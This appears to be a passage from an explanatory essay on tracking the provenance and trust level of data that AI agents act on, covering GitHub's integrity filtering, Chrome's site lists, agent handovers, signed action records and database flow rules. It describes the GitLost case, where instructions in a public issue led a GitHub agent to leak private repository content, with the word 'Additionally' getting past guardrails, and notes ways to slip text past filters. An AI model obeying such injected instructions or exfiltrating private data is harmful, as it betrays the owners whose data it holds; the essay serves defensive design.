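GitHub Agentic Workflows instead removes untrusted text before the agent reads it. A maintainer describes a recurring job, such as sorting new issues, in plain English, and a coding agent carries it out on GitHub's automation service. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that GitHub moved the tool out of public preview on 28 October and made it available on its free and paid plans.

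GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out five levels of trust, based on who wrote something and whether a maintainer has accepted it.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that have been accepted into the main code |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
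| None | Content from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from users the maintainers have blocked |

A workflow sets the lowest level its agent may read, and the software removes everything below it from tool results. The agent never reads the removed text, so that text can't taint the rest of the run. But the agent also can't help with a stranger's bug report unless somebody lowers the level or endorses the report. A maintainer can endorse it by adding a chosen tag, or with a thumbs-up where the workflow allows it. The endorsement appears to apply to the report rather than to a particular version of its text, so its author might get new instructions past the filter by editing it afterwards. Maloyan and Namiot's approvals avoid this because each covers one exact action.

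According to GitHub, public repositories get the "approved" level by default, and private ones get no filter. The levels also depend on accounts, so if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, comments posted from it count as approved.

### Does the trigger change what an agent may do?

A workflow can start when a person presses a button or types a command, when an event such as a new issue occurs, or on a schedule. GitHub's *Triggers* shows that the same workflow can have several of these triggers. For example, the shorthand "daily" sets up a schedule and also lets people start the workflow by hand. Permissions are part of the workflow's configuration, so the agent ordinarily has the same permissions on a scheduled run that nobody is watching as when a maintainer starts it and watches.

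The trigger mainly affects whether a run may begin. By default, GitHub doesn't run these workflows on code changes proposed from a fork (somebody else's copy of the repository). A maintainer can also require a person's approval before each run, or skip runs depending on who wrote the triggering comment. In March, GitHub (2026) announced plans for central rules on who and which events may trigger workflows. These rules are close to a policy on initiator labels, but they apply to the whole run rather than to each action in it. They also depend on identifying the initiator, and when one workflow starts another, GitHub may record its own automation account as the actor, whether a person or another agent began the chain.

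Other limits apply regardless of how the run started. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "stage and vet all writes" among the design's principles. The agent has read-only access by default. It requests changes, and a separate job with its own permissions makes them after checks on, for example, how many there are and whether they contain secrets. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission or any custom jobs a developer adds.

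They also didn't prevent a leak that the security company Noma demonstrated in July and named GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started whenever somebody assigned an issue. Its agent could read all the organisation's repositories and post comments. Noma's researchers opened a public issue containing instructions, and the agent copied private content into a public comment. Beginning an instruction with the word "Additionally" was enough to get past GitHub's guardrails. The workflow was supposed to post comments, so permission to comment didn't distinguish the leak from a normal reply.

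The Next Web's *GitLost* reports the researchers' view that the flaw can't be fixed in code. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow the instruction, but code could still refuse to post private data on a public page, as in Microsoft's example. Before the October release, GitHub Next wrote in its post introducing integrity filtering that its software tracked data from private repositories but did not yet use this confidentiality label to block leaks.

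### Chrome's lists of sites

Google's Chrome browser restricts its agent by website instead of labelling each piece of text. In the design Google published in December 2025, each task has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component, which has no access to web page content, decides whether a new site is relevant enough to add. This makes it harder for a hostile page to send the agent to the owner's bank during a task unrelated to banking.

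The lists are less useful when a task needs both sites. If the owner asks Chrome to pay the piano teacher using details from her website, both her website and the bank's belong on the lists, and a false account number can pass from her site to the bank's. Chrome also asks for confirmation before certain sensitive steps, including payments, which would give the owner a last chance to notice the false number.

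### From the assistant to the bank

Suppose the household assistant has correctly labelled the payment to the emailed account as (person, untrusted). The assistant passes the job to a payment sub-agent. The sub-agent calls a payments company's server, which instructs the bank. The labels can disappear at each step.

The first handover may be just a sentence, such as "pay the piano teacher £120 to this account". Unless the software sends the labels separately, the sub-agent will treat the number as part of a trusted request. Attacks passed between agents this way in the tests of CaMeL by Peters-Gill and colleagues. If the labels survive that step, the payments company's server may still ignore them and save the number in a database table that has a column for the payee's account but none for its origin. The next month, the assistant would find the thief's number in the list of saved payees,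 with nothing to distinguish it from one the owner had typed in. Exporting the list to a file also loses the labels.

The bank also has little information about who acted. If the agent uses the owner's login, the bank's records show the owner making a payment. Participants at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) warned of a "traceability crisis" because most login and logging systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action. They considered existing provenance methods too brittle for actions that happen fast and are hard to reverse.

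When data comes back without labels, the assistant's software can assign cautious ones by default. Microsoft suggests treating results from tools that deal with the outside world as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private. These defaults could stop the second payment to the thief, but they would also delay payments to everyone else on the company's list, and they can't identify who started the first payment.

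A company that receives labels from another company has no particular reason to believe them. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, argues that the EU's AI Act probably requires agents' web requests and browser actions to carry a mark showing that they came from AI. The mark could be as simple as one extra line in the request, which someone could delete. Chan therefore proposes digital signatures, which let the recipient check who made a mark and whether anyone has altered it. A signature can't stop someone from removing the mark, but a bank could refuse requests without a signed mark.

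### Credentials that name the user and the agent

One fix is to stop agents from using their owners' logins. OAuth token exchange, an internet standard adopted in 2020, before today's agents existed, lets a login token name both the person whose authority is in use and the program acting for them. The bank could then record "the household assistant, for the owner". Tokens can also list earlier programs in a chain, such as the assistant that called the payment sub-agent. These earlier entries are for information only, so the bank isn't supposed to base its access decision on them.

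Such a token would show the bank who is acting for whom. But the assistant could use the same kind of token for a payment the owner had just requested and for one that was its own idea, and the token wouldn't show where the account number came from.

The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. Among other things, NIST asked how to link an agent's logged actions to a person's authorisation, which is another form of the initiator question. NIST sought comments on a possible project, and the paper sets no requirements.

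### Signed records of what an agent did

Other proposals would give each action a signed record that can be passed to other systems. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) combines three of these proposals. The first proposal's "capsule" records what the agent did, including attempts that software blocked. The second records whether somebody permitted the action, and the third records where the information the agent relied on came from and whether the agent's software had quarantined that source. For the payment to the thief, the combined record could show that the payment went through and that the owner had permitted it, but that the account number came from a quarantined email.

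The capsule contains references to the other two records instead of copies. Someone checking it is supposed to fetch them and confirm that the permission covers this action and, if its maker says the agent didn't rely on quarantined memories, that this is true. Rampalli warns that a reference is not proof until someone has followed it. Even then, dishonest software can sign a false record. The extension also has no field for whether a person, a timer or the agent started the action.

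Rampalli's document is an internet draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires on 6 January 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it, and it depends on companion drafts that are also unfinished. Software that checks only the basic capsule must accept a capsule with this extension but may ignore the additions, so the labels could go unread here too.

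### Tracking rows in a database

Databases need a different solution because one query can combine thousands of records into a result that doesn't show which ones contributed. In June 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, released *data flow control*, which enforces rules about how queries may derive new rows from old ones.

Its main example is an agent that prepares a tax return by reading a table of receipts and filling in a table of expenses. US law lets the taxpayer deduct only half the cost of a business meal. An ordinary access rule can't enforce this, because the agent needs to read every receipt, and a check on the expenses table can't determine which receipt was for a meal. Data flow control rewrites the agent's query before it runs, so that the database compares each new expense with the receipt it came from and drops the expenses that break the rule. Another rule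 requires every expense to come from an actual receipt, so an invented expense fails even if its values happen to match a real one.

The group also tried having two leading models judge whether queries broke the meal rule. With ten queries per setting, half of them violations, the models were right at most 50% of the time, and the better one reached 50% by rejecting every query. The test was small and covered one rule, but the models had to judge something that wasn't in the query text. Rewriting the query gave the right answer by design and added about 0.1 milliseconds to a 100-millisecond query.

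A payments company could use the same method to require every account number in a payment to come from a row its customer had confirmed. But so far the rules apply only within a single query. If an agent copies receipts into a temporary table and fills in the expenses from there, the link between the expenses and the original receipts is lost. The rules also don't yet follow data between tool calls, and the payment to the thief involves several queries and several tool calls.

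### A record of people

A full record of where an action came from also shows whose messages the agent read, who approved what and when the owner was at home. For the £120 payment, it could include the owner's calendar note, the teacher's email and the name of anyone else copied in. These people may never have agreed to let an agent process their messages, let alone to let another company store the result.

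When GitHub's filter hides a comment from an agent, it logs the comment author's username and relationship to the project, so the log accumulates the usernames of strangers whose words the agent never used. GitHub's labels for private repositories originally listed the usernames of everyone with access. By mid-May, GitHub had replaced the list with a single "private" marker, and the client looked up who had access only when it needed to decide whether data could leave. This keeps the usernames out of every message in between, but a recipient who isn't allowed to look them up can't use the label.

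Chan suggests a similar compromise for actions that reach other companies. The mark on an action could contain a pseudonym for the user, which only the agent's provider can connect to a person. A website that noticed abuse could report the pseudonym without learning who was behind it. Rampalli recommends that whoever checks a provenance record delete what they looked up as soon as they have decided, because the record can reveal every source an agent has read. The bank would then know when it checked the payment that the account number had come from an email, but might be unable to show this a month later, when the owner asks where the money went.
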